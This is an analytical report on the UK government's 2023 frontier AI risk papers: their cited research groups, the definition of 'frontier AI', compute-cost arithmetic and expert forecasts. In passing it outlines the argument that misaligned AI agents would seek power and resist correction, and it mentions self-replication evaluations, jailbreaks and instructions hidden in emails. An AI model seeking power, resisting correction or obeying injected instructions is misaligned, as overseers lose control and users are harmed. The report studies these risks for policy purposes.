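# The UK government's October 2023 frontier AI risk papers and the research they drew on

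## The papers and the research groups behind their sources

In the last week of October 2023 the UK government published four papers on the risks of frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. It wrote them for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Much of their subject matter was already familiar to policymakers, including cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation, bias and lost jobs. The papers also discussed the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, leading to catastrophe or even human extinction. Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and a few non-profit organisations had worked on that possibility since the 2000s, and the leading AI companies had taken it up. Their work is cited throughout the footnotes. Whether the government adopted their views or only reported them depends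 on the wording of particular claims.

### The four papers

The main paper is *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its publication page is dated 25 October 2023. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, followed on 26 October, the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI. In the paper, DSIT described what frontier models could do in 2023 and how they might improve, then sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. A panel of outside experts commented on the text. In its conclusion, DSIT called for more research into AI risk and proposed no new law.

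Two annexes accompanied the main paper. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and looked ahead to 2030 using five scenarios, which it did not present as predictions. It also warned that many of the annex's references were preprints, which researchers post before a journal has reviewed them.

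Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, looks much less far ahead and leaves out military uses. It draws on intelligence assessments as well as published research and expresses likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20% and "almost certain" means 95 to 100%. It concludes that by 2025 generative AI is "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly ...". The web version has no footnotes or reference list, so an outside reader cannot trace its judgements to particular studies. Anyone tracing the government's claims to their sources therefore has to work mainly from the discussion paper and Annex A.

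DSIT published the fourth paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), or the processes paper, on 27 October. It lists nine kinds of safety practice that AI companies might adopt, from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting them against theft. The government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and it offered the list as a guide to reading them. Six companies published their policies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

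The government's disclaimers about policy differ between the papers. The publication page for the discussion paper has the sentence "It does not represent government policy", and inside the paper DSIT adds that the text does not represent the views of the review panel either. GO-Science put "Not a statement of government policy" at the head of Annex A. The processes paper has a looser disclaimer, that it should not be taken as "government policy that must be enacted". This rules out an obligation on companies more clearly than it rules out official approval of the ideas. The web version of Annex B has no disclaimer of its own, and the nearest is the general one on the publication page.

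Ministers nevertheless wanted the papers to be taken seriously. In the government's announcement, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the publication "a watershed moment" and said that no other country had yet produced a formal summary of AI's risks. The papers were an official account of those risks, but no particular policy followed from them.

In October 2023 GO-Science promised a fuller account of its scenarios "shortly". That account, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), is the fifth document in the set. Its title page is dated January 2024, but the government did not add it to the discussion paper's page, as Annex C, until 28 April 2025. It describes the same five scenarios in more detail and includes the results of a small public consultation. GO-Science has since rewritten the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), again with a note that the text is not a statement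 of policy. The delegates at Bletchley Park had only the short versions of the scenarios in Annex A.

### The research groups

The notes in the discussion paper usually give a title, an author and a year, but seldom the author's employer, so a reader new to the field would not see how often the same few institutions come up.

The oldest of the specialist groups was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, especially existential risk. GO-Science defines that term in Annex A as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse". Bostrom and other philosophers also count the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could happen even if people survived. DSIT cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a mathematical model of an AI race that he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. GO-Science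 cites two surveys in which Bostrom and colleagues asked experts when machines might reach human-level intelligence. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

Cambridge has two centres with overlapping staff. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Its researchers work on engineered pandemics and extreme climate change as well as AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with a broader remit that includes the ethics of AI systems already in use. Researchers from both centres advised GO-Science on Annex A.

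The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, also began at Oxford. The political scientist Allan Dafoe led it as a programme within the Future of Humanity Institute from 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. It studies what governments and companies should do about AI more than how the systems work. DSIT's sources include Dafoe's writing on competition between developers and work on market concentration by Anton Korinek, who led GovAI's research on the economics of AI. By the time of the summit, Dafoe had moved to Google DeepMind.

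ARC Evals, now METR, tests whether AI models can do dangerous things on their own. It was a team within the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, until December 2023, when it became independent under its new name. The discussion paper relies on one ARC Evals study in several places. The team gave four AI agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, tasks relevant to surviving and copying themselves without human help. The agents were unreliable even at listing the top ten BBC news stories but had some partial successes, and DSIT cites both findings.

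The British government continued to use METR's measurements. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science reports METR's estimates of the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time. In March 2024, that was a task that would take a person around four minutes, and by February 2026 it was one that would take 12 hours.

Epoch, now Epoch AI, collects data on the computing power, training data and money used to develop AI. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues started it in 2022. Two of the discussion paper's charts and much of its evidence on growth in computing power came from Epoch. These are measurements of past trends, and a reader can accept them without holding any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

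Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for part of this work. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI and Epoch. DSIT's notes also cite four of its own researchers, without mentioning the organisation: Ajeya Cotra on how far language models had surprised forecasters, Tom Davidson on how fast progress might become, Holden Karnofsky on when human-level AI might arrive, and Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems would seek power.

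The three AI companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT. DeepMind began in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it merged with another Google research team in 2023. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. The companies build the systems the papers are about, and their staff also wrote a good part of the evidence, including reports on what GPT-4 could do and experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals.

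That double role weakens the evidence, as GO-Science recognised in Annex A. It noted that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent researchers generally could not inspect the models. The problem is less serious for the companies' findings about faults in their own systems, which they had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

Many of the sources come from outside these groups. The passages on jobs draw largely on economists such as David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, while the passages on bias and disinformation draw largely on university computer scientists, regulators and news reports. The specialist groups supply more of the material on competition between developers and on loss of control.

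### The argument for existential risk from AI

Much of the specialist groups' work on AI concerns one argument. Developers may build AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, and these agents may become better than people at skills that bring influence, such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such an agent has the goals its developers intended, so its goals may be wrong. Money, computing power, freedom from interference and staying switched on would usually help an agent achieve its final goal, whatever that is. An agent with the wrong goals would therefore tend to gain power and resist correction. People may fail to stop it, and they may not get a second chance. A critic can reject the argument by denying any of these steps.

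### Cited, echoed and endorsed

A footnote to Bostrom does not show that the government agreed with Bostrom. For each claim, it helps to separate three findings:

- Cited: the authors name a source.
- Echoed: they repeat the source's claim or its reasoning, whether or not they name it.
- Endorsed: they assert the claim in their own voice, without handing it to "some experts".

In the discussion paper, DSIT reports two views of the scenario in which AI systems act to reduce human control, and endorses neither. Some researchers doubt whether anyone can assess such hypothetical futures, and DSIT cites an article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna for this view. Others believe the scenario is "the default consequence of the current trajectory of AI development", and here DSIT cites a 2023 article about Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California,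 Berkeley.

Two sentences earlier, DSIT writes without the qualifier "some argue" that "Many possible unintended goals would be advanced by reducing human control". It cites the seventh chapter of *Superintelligence* for this claim, and both repeats and endorses it. In the next sentence, DSIT makes a weaker claim, that a future system "might" be disposed to reduce human control. DSIT endorses this as a possibility without saying how likely it is, so an account that dropped the "might" would overstate how far DSIT agrees.

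Borrowing is harder to establish where there is no citation. In the processes paper, the section on responsible capability scaling recommends that companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if they reach one without the agreed safeguards. The section has no footnotes. Anthropic had published a very similar policy the month before, and the government acknowledged in general terms that it had gathered ideas from companies and research institutes. The government probably drew on Anthropic's policy, but this is inferred from the similarity and timing.

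DSIT also made claims of its own without citing a source. Early in the discussion paper, it calls loss of trust in AI "the overarching risk", because this would "permanently deny us and future generations" the technology's benefits. Philosophers define an existential catastrophe in similar terms, but the loss DSIT describes comes from people turning away from AI, and the philosophers may not have influenced its wording.

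## The definition of "frontier AI"

In its discussion paper, the UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable" general-purpose models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the ...". In October 2023 this meant mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, though DSIT added that future frontier systems might use another technology. GO-Science used the same wording in Annex A and called it "the government's chosen definition".

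Both papers cite the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, which DSIT issued in September 2023. DSIT wrote there that its understanding "builds on a number of existing definitions" used by civil society and companies, but it named none of them, so readers have to compare wordings to see where the definition came from.

### Two earlier definitions

The first likely source is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues), published on 6 July 2023. It defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Markus Anderljung and three of his 23 co-authors were affiliated with GovAI. The others included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and academics from Cambridge, Harvard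 and Toronto.

The second definition came from industry. On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of frontier models. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defines these as large models that handle many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", without requiring that they be dangerous.

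The government first used GovAI's definition. On 7 September it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million expert unit, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, it said the new name acknowledged the unit's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The technology news site UKTN (2023) reported that the Taskforce defined frontier AI as foundation models with possible "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". GovAI had used exactly these words in a July blog post about the paper. The blog Making Science Public quoted that post in its history of the term.

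By the end of September, DSIT had replaced this with the comparison between models, in wording much closer to the companies'. In its introduction to the summit, DSIT gave no reason for the change. Read strictly, the Forum's definition excludes the best model already on sale, because no model can exceed itself. DSIT usefully changed the wording to "match or exceed", which includes that model.

### The proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation*

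Many existing and proposed AI rules apply to particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the most severe risks from frontier models.

They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers use more computing power and data, a model's overall performance improves smoothly, but particular skills may appear suddenly. Their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledged a debate over whether such jumps are real. Nobody can test for every skill in advance. Users also find new ones after release, by training the model on more data, connecting it to tools such as a search engine, or asking it to reason step by step.

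The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from using a released model to cause harm. Users write prompts that get round its safeguards, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Harm may also depend on facts the developer cannot see, such as whether someone is using the model's writing skills for a company's internal communications or for disinformation.

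The proliferation problem concerns who can get hold of a model. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, which meant many more people could misuse one than build one. A developer might publish its model, a competitor might reproduce it, or a thief might steal it. When Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted copies online within about a week, in breach of Meta's terms.

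The authors concluded that regulation should start while a company is still developing a model and continue after release. They proposed three "building blocks":

- Safety standards, which governments, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop together.
- Information for regulators, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Ways to make companies comply, from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

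The paper said voluntary certification would probably not be enough on its own. A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new medicine, and a company might also need a licence to develop the model. The paper said licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and proposed keeping it for the highest-risk work.

They also suggested initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people could control it, and outside experts would test it too. The terms of release would depend on the results. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. One with some severe risks and some safe uses would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If safeguards could not contain the risk, the developer would withhold the model and consider deleting it. After release, developers would repeat a lighter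 assessment, perhaps every three months.

The authors warned that their own plan could concentrate power in a few companies through licensing, give industry too much influence over the regulator, and let a government abuse its control over the technology.

DSIT made little visible use of this paper. None of the 279 notes in the discussion paper cites it. The UK government's processes paper cites it once, in note 5, to support the claim that some training data may enhance a model's dangerous capabilities, a minor point in a paper about regulation. The discussion paper covers all three of GovAI's problems but cites other studies as evidence. Many researchers had described these problems by then, so the overlap is weak evidence that DSIT borrowed from GovAI.

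The wording is closer in the processes paper's list of key terms, where DSIT defined dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm "due to intentional misuse or accident". Anderljung and colleagues had written of severe harms "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". DSIT also thanked GovAI for contributing to the paper. DSIT did not take up the proposals for fines and licences.

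### Danger and rank

Under GovAI's definition, a model counts as frontier AI because of the harm it might do. If the best model in the world could do no serious harm, there would be no frontier AI. If ten models could, all ten would count, including any that newer systems had surpassed. The government's definition instead depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models, so there is always some frontier AI, however safe it is, and a dangerous model no longer counts once its competitors have surpassed it.

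The government's definition has a practical advantage, because nobody has to judge a model's danger before deciding whether it counts. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their own definition requires this judgement and called it too imprecise for use in regulation. Some of them preferred to define the frontier as work on new and broad capabilities, which is close to what DSIT did. But DSIT named no test for deciding whether one model matches another, and it did not say whether a model has to match the leaders at everything or only at most things.

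The choice of definition also affects what a reader accepts by using the term. The Taskforce's definition included a possible threat to global security. Someone using DSIT's later wording can agree that GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 and still think its risks were small. DSIT therefore had to argue for the risks separately, and it moved away from the researchers who had tied the term to catastrophe.

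### Hard cases and the summit's scope

DSIT illustrated its definition with a diagram, Figure 1, of what the summit would cover. Frontier AI is in scope, as is "Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities", such as models for bioengineering. Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small set of tasks. Low-risk narrow systems are out of scope, as are "Sub-frontier foundation models", which are general models that have fallen behind the leading models.

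The diagram and the definitions give different answers for some models:

| Model | Government's definition | Summit diagram | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Out: too narrow | Out, if low-risk | Out: too narrow |
| A protein-design tool that could help someone make a weapon | Out: too narrow | In | Out: needs separate rules |
| An openly released general model, one generation behind | Out, unless it still matches the leaders | Out | In, if it could be dangerous enough |
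| GPT-4, a leading model in 2023 | In during 2023, out once others overtook it | Same | Depends on danger, whatever its age |

Immediately after the diagram, DSIT wrote that the discussion paper would not cover powerful narrow systems "like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3". The diagram sets the scope of the summit, not the paper, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but delegates who were to discuss dangerous narrow AI had a background paper that excluded it. Despite this exclusion, the paper's section on biological and chemical weapons discusses AlphaFold2 and RFDiffusion, a protein design tool, because a language model can make specialised tools like these easier to use.

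In its introduction to the summit, DSIT gave a sensible reason for including some narrow AI, which was that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. As a result, whether a narrow system was in scope depended on how dangerous it was, while for a general system it depended on how capable it was compared with other models. A dangerous bioengineering tool could therefore be in scope when an older general model with the same ability was not.

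Openly released models are the most serious of these cases. DSIT warned in the discussion paper that open release is permanent and that others can cheaply remove a model's safety features. It added that better tools and further training can improve a model long after its release. A model may therefore become more dangerous after it is no longer at the frontier. As a partial remedy, Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements on the open release of models that fall just short of the main threshold.

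Whether GPT-4 counts as frontier AI depends on what "today's" means in the definition. If it means October 2023, every later model that matches GPT-4 is frontier AI, and the category grows every year. DSIT probably meant the threshold to rise as models improve, because it was also working to identify where the frontier was and "where it may advance to in the future".

### Objections to the term

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained before the summit that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that most of the risks under discussion were imaginary. He was probably wrong about the term's origin, because Making Science Public found it in Chinese and American news reports from 2018, where it meant advanced research and did not imply danger. The definition better supports his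 complaint about industry, since DSIT's wording is closer to that of the four companies in the Frontier Model Forum than to GovAI's.

Other critics object to the word "frontier". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, argues for rejecting the term altogether. Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) ties the word to the conquest of the American West and the racism and violence that came with it. It warns that talk of a frontier, with land free for the taking, has been used to justify exploitation and could be used that way again with AI.

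People often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably, according to the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. "Frontier AI" also has associations that a government may not want. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups it with other terms common in discussions of how AI could cause existential catastrophe.

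The usual argument for defining frontier AI narrowly is that strict rules need a narrow target. Anderljung and colleagues presented their proposed rules as an addition to other AI regulation, aimed at a few expensive projects, and also called for urgent action on the harms of existing systems. In the processes paper, DSIT similarly wanted to spare smaller and lower-risk developers a long list of safety measures. In its introduction to the summit, it argued that existing national and international work was the best way to address bias, misinformation and job losses.

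This is a good reason to have a narrow category, but it does not require the word "frontier", and it does not address Stilgoe's complaint about priorities. A summit has limited time, and ministers give less attention to the topics its hosts leave to other bodies.

### Definitions in later laws

Legislators needed a test that companies could apply themselves, and most chose computing power. Maldonado compares their definitions in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York adopted California's language in March 2026 when it amended its RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 has the same definition. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI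 Act, would follow them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* had already given 10^26 operations in July 2023 as an example of a threshold that might identify potentially dangerous models. The Biden administration used the same figure in an executive order that October, in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That comparison makes the EU's test the closest of these to the British definition.

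Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations, no model on the market had used that much computation in training. Grok 3 became the first to exceed the figure in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers are also learning to get similar abilities from less training, or to derive a small model from a large one, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw part of this in 2023 and suggested a threshold that would fall as training became more efficient.

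Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks. That would bring American law closer to the definition the British government used in early September 2023 and then dropped.

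## Forecasts of AI progress and human-level AI

Under the government's definition, the standard for frontier AI rises whenever the best models improve, so DSIT also had to consider how much they would improve. In the government's discussion paper, DSIT forecast that rapid progress was "likely to continue for several years". It was less sure when AI might match human experts at most work, and it reported disagreement about the timing. It also said that AI systems might speed up AI research, which would leave people less time to prepare for the risks.

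### The case for continued progress

DSIT attributed progress mainly to compute, data and algorithms. Compute here means the number of operations a computer performs to train a model. This way of analysing progress came from OpenAI, Epoch and the policy researcher Ben Buchanan. DSIT gave a growth rate for each input:

- Compute had grown 55 million-fold in a decade. This is almost sixfold a year, or a doubling every four to five months. DSIT cited two Epoch papers, one by Sevilla and colleagues and one by Ben Cottier.
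- Better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. DSIT cited a 2020 OpenAI paper and a 2022 Epoch paper on computer vision. For language models, the main subject of the discussion paper, it relied on an Epoch analysis that had not yet come out.
- Training data had grown by more than 50% a year, or about 58-fold over a decade. The source was an Epoch paper on whether developers will run out of data, and DSIT cited it again later for that worry.

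According to DSIT's note 73, spending on compute had roughly tripled each year, while the price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year. Together these rates give growth in compute of about 4.3-fold a year (3 ÷ 0.7), or two million-fold over ten years, which is far short of 55 million. DSIT did not explain the gap. It rounded the yearly rates, and they may describe a slower period than the decade as a whole. Either figure counts as rapid growth, but long extrapolations call for caution because small differences in a yearly rate become very large over time.

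Developers kept buying more compute because of scaling laws. To find one, researchers train models of many sizes, measure how badly each predicts the next word in a text, and fit a curve to the results. They then use the curve to predict a larger model's error before building it. DSIT cited the two best-known papers, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). It noted that the pattern had held over many orders of magnitude, though nobody knew how long it would continue.

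DSIT added that models which predict text better also tend to score better on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, but said "we cannot currently reliably predict ahead of time" which specific new abilities a larger model will have. Scaling laws are good evidence that models will improve overall, but they cannot be used to predict when a model will be able to do a particular job or help with a particular crime.

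DSIT also argued that a limit on any one input was "unlikely to stop progress in AI as a whole", because hardware and algorithms were improving, spending was rising, and developers could also improve finished models cheaply.

GO-Science was more cautious in the UK government's Annex A. It wrote that the current approach would probably falter if compute became scarce, the scaling laws levelled off, good training data ran out, or people adopted AI more slowly than expected. The two positions are compatible, since the field could find another approach if this one faltered. But DSIT treated its inputs as more independent than they are. The same investment pays for chips, data and the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a fall in investment would slow all three.

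Even so, GO-Science called it "almost certain", or at least 95% likely, that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers kept their access to data, compute, funding and skills. That condition rules out most of the ways the forecast could fail.

### The cost of a training run in 2030

DSIT did not expect the recent growth to continue indefinitely. To sustain it past 2030, it wrote, developers would have to find new sources of data and spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on compute for a single training run. Note 89 contains the sum behind this. The compute to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $50 million, spending was growing about threefold a year, and after another seven years a run would cost "$150b". The arithmetic gives a lower figure:

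$50 million × 3^7 = $50 million × 2,187 ≈ $109 billion

DSIT's result is therefore about 37% too high. A growth rate of 3.14, which rounds to three, would produce $150 billion, so DSIT may have calculated with unrounded numbers, but it did not show its working.

The starting cost makes a larger difference. In note 18, DSIT reported that OpenAI's chief executive had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. He may have included expenses other than the compute for training, such as staff. If $100 million is the right starting point, the cost after seven years is $219 billion. Changing the growth rate moves the answer further still:

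| Yearly growth in spending | Cost after seven years, from $50 million | Cost after seven years, from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $31 billion | $61 billion |
| 3-fold | $109 billion | $219 billion |
| 3.5-fold | $322 billion | $643 billion |

The main text's "hundreds of billions of pounds" is also higher than the note's figure. At the October 2023 exchange rate, $150 billion was roughly £120 billion and $109 billion was about £90 billion, although one more year of threefold growth would bring either amount into the hundreds of billions. DSIT's conclusion still holds despite these errors, because even the lowest figure in the table is about 600 times the cost DSIT gave for GPT-4's compute. Few companies could pay that for one model, and none could keep tripling their spending for long.

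DSIT's trends also imply that reproducing older AI abilities becomes cheap. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year and the price of compute falls 30% a year, repeating GPT-4's $50 million training run would cost about $32,000 after seven years. DSIT did not make this calculation. The price of using AI has also fallen steeply. Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster than it had for any earlier transformative technology.

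### Expert surveys on human-level AI

DSIT then turned to autonomous agents that could perform "most economically valuable tasks better than human experts". This description closely follows the goal in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which was to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". DSIT quoted the charter in a note to its next sentence.

DSIT reported that several leading companies thought they might succeed this decade, and cited OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis. For a wider view it used three surveys of researchers who had published work on machine learning:

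| Survey, as DSIT describes it | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace and colleagues, 2018 | 406 | 20% |
| Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | 296 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 734 | 17% |

According to DSIT, the median (middle) respondent in some of these surveys saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. Someone who gives a 10% chance still thinks it much more likely that no such machine will exist by then.

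DSIT acknowledged criticism of the AI Impacts survey's low response rate. By DSIT's figures, more than 3,500 of those invited did not reply. If researchers who expected human-level AI soon were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the whole field's confidence in that forecast. The two earlier survey teams had checked for such a bias and found no significant one, but DSIT noted that they could not rule out unmeasured differences.

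GO-Science also objected that the surveys were hard to compare because they used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples or poor designs. It cited an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone.

The two papers also report different survey results. DSIT gave the date by which respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI. GO-Science gave the dates for a 50% chance, which ranged from 2040 to 2068 in surveys conducted between 2011 and 2022. Both choices are defensible. A government preparing for serious risks should care about a 10% chance, but a reader who sees only DSIT's figure may conclude that researchers expected human-level AI around 2035.

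GO-Science's range draws partly on two Oxford surveys, one from 2011 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and one from 2014 by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. GO-Science did not say which survey produced which date. It listed the Oxford surveys with others going back to 1973 and applied the same criticisms to all of them. It therefore used Bostrom's data without adopting his views on what human-level AI would do.

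DSIT relied more on researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It wrote that forecasts from trends in computing costs and research effort "sometimes conclude" that the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is greater than 10%. Its only source for these forecasts was a 2021 article by Holden Karnofsky. It cited only Ajeya Cotra for the statement that recent progress had surprised both forecasters and machine learning experts. Elsewhere it cited her and a review of forecasts from a 2016 survey for the more mixed finding that progress had greatly exceeded expert predictions in many areas and fallen short in others.

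DSIT wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern. It cited a survey of language-processing researchers and an article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is imminent. It added that people had often predicted AI breakthroughs that did not happen. These doubts do not contradict the survey results, because a researcher can give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035 and still not expect it by 2043.

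### Doubts about dates in Annex A

GO-Science also asked the experts it consulted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. They had no agreed definition, but most people use the term for a system that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070, with "never" also among the answers. Several people at frontier AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. GO-Science warned that its sample was not representative and that it gave the range only to illustrate how uncertain experts were.

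Much of the disagreement among experts was about how developers would reach human-level AI. Some thought that scaling up the existing kind of model with more compute, data and money would be enough. Others thought this approach had limits and that developers would need new model designs, better algorithms and better hardware.

GO-Science observed that many people who predicted that AGI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it, and explained how that interest might work. Companies need investors, who are attracted by the impression that a model is powerful, and large numbers of users, whose data helps improve the model. GO-Science judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. DSIT reported the companies' hopes for this decade without a similar warning, so its passage was less careful than the annex published with it.

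GO-Science was also sceptical of forecasting from trends, because such forecasts may leave out laws, public attitudes and what people could achieve by combining several AI systems. To illustrate the range of forecasts, it cited Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might take off and a paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%.

GO-Science also wrote that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because the risks of a model come from what it can do and how people use it. A system that far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind them at others would not count as AGI, but it could still be dangerous. GO-Science built its five scenarios for 2030 around several uncertainties instead of a date for AGI.

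This advice is good for most policy. A government can defend hospitals against AI-assisted hackers without knowing when AGI will arrive. The advice is less helpful for the argument that AI could escape human control, because that argument depends on one system having several abilities at once, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Dates still matter, because they determine how long a government has to prepare.

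### Progress since 2023

The forecast of continued rapid progress has proved correct, and money for compute did not run short. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd estimated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. These rates all exceed the threefold growth in spending that DSIT assumed in note 89, although revenue is not the same as spending on training. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI as a whole was speeding up.

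AI agents changed more than DSIT had described. In 2023 it wrote that agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. GO-Science later published METR estimates implying that the length of task leading models could complete doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

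Agents still did not meet DSIT's description of advanced AI. To see whether AI could automate their organisation, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". The sample is small and comes from one organisation, but the tasks are the kind of skilled office work that DSIT's description covers. The earliest estimate in Annex A, 2025, was too early by that standard. The surveys' dates could still prove right, and the speed of progress since 2023 makes the earlier ones more plausible than they looked at the time.

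### AI's part in AI research

In 2023 DSIT could identify only a few ways AI was helping to improve AI: models produced training data, wrote code and helped to design other models. DSIT wrote that people still did most AI research, but that more automation "may accelerate the pace of AI progress significantly". It cited Davidson's article *Continuous doesn't mean slow* and a 2019 report by Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute. It cited Davidson again for the idea that a leading company could use its own AI systems to extend its lead. DSIT endorsed these researchers' reasoning as a possibility, but gave no probability or date.

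The most extreme version of this idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help and each generation speeds up the next. The evidence from 2026 concerns an earlier stage, in which people use AI to do their research faster.

In trials with experienced software developers, METR (2026) found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down, while newer data suggested that later tools made them faster. The trials required developers to do some tasks without AI, which became a problem as the tools improved. In its February update, METR (2026) said that it was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the heaviest AI users too, so its estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

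The AI companies have more direct evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments, but OpenAI noted that its compute had grown too, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

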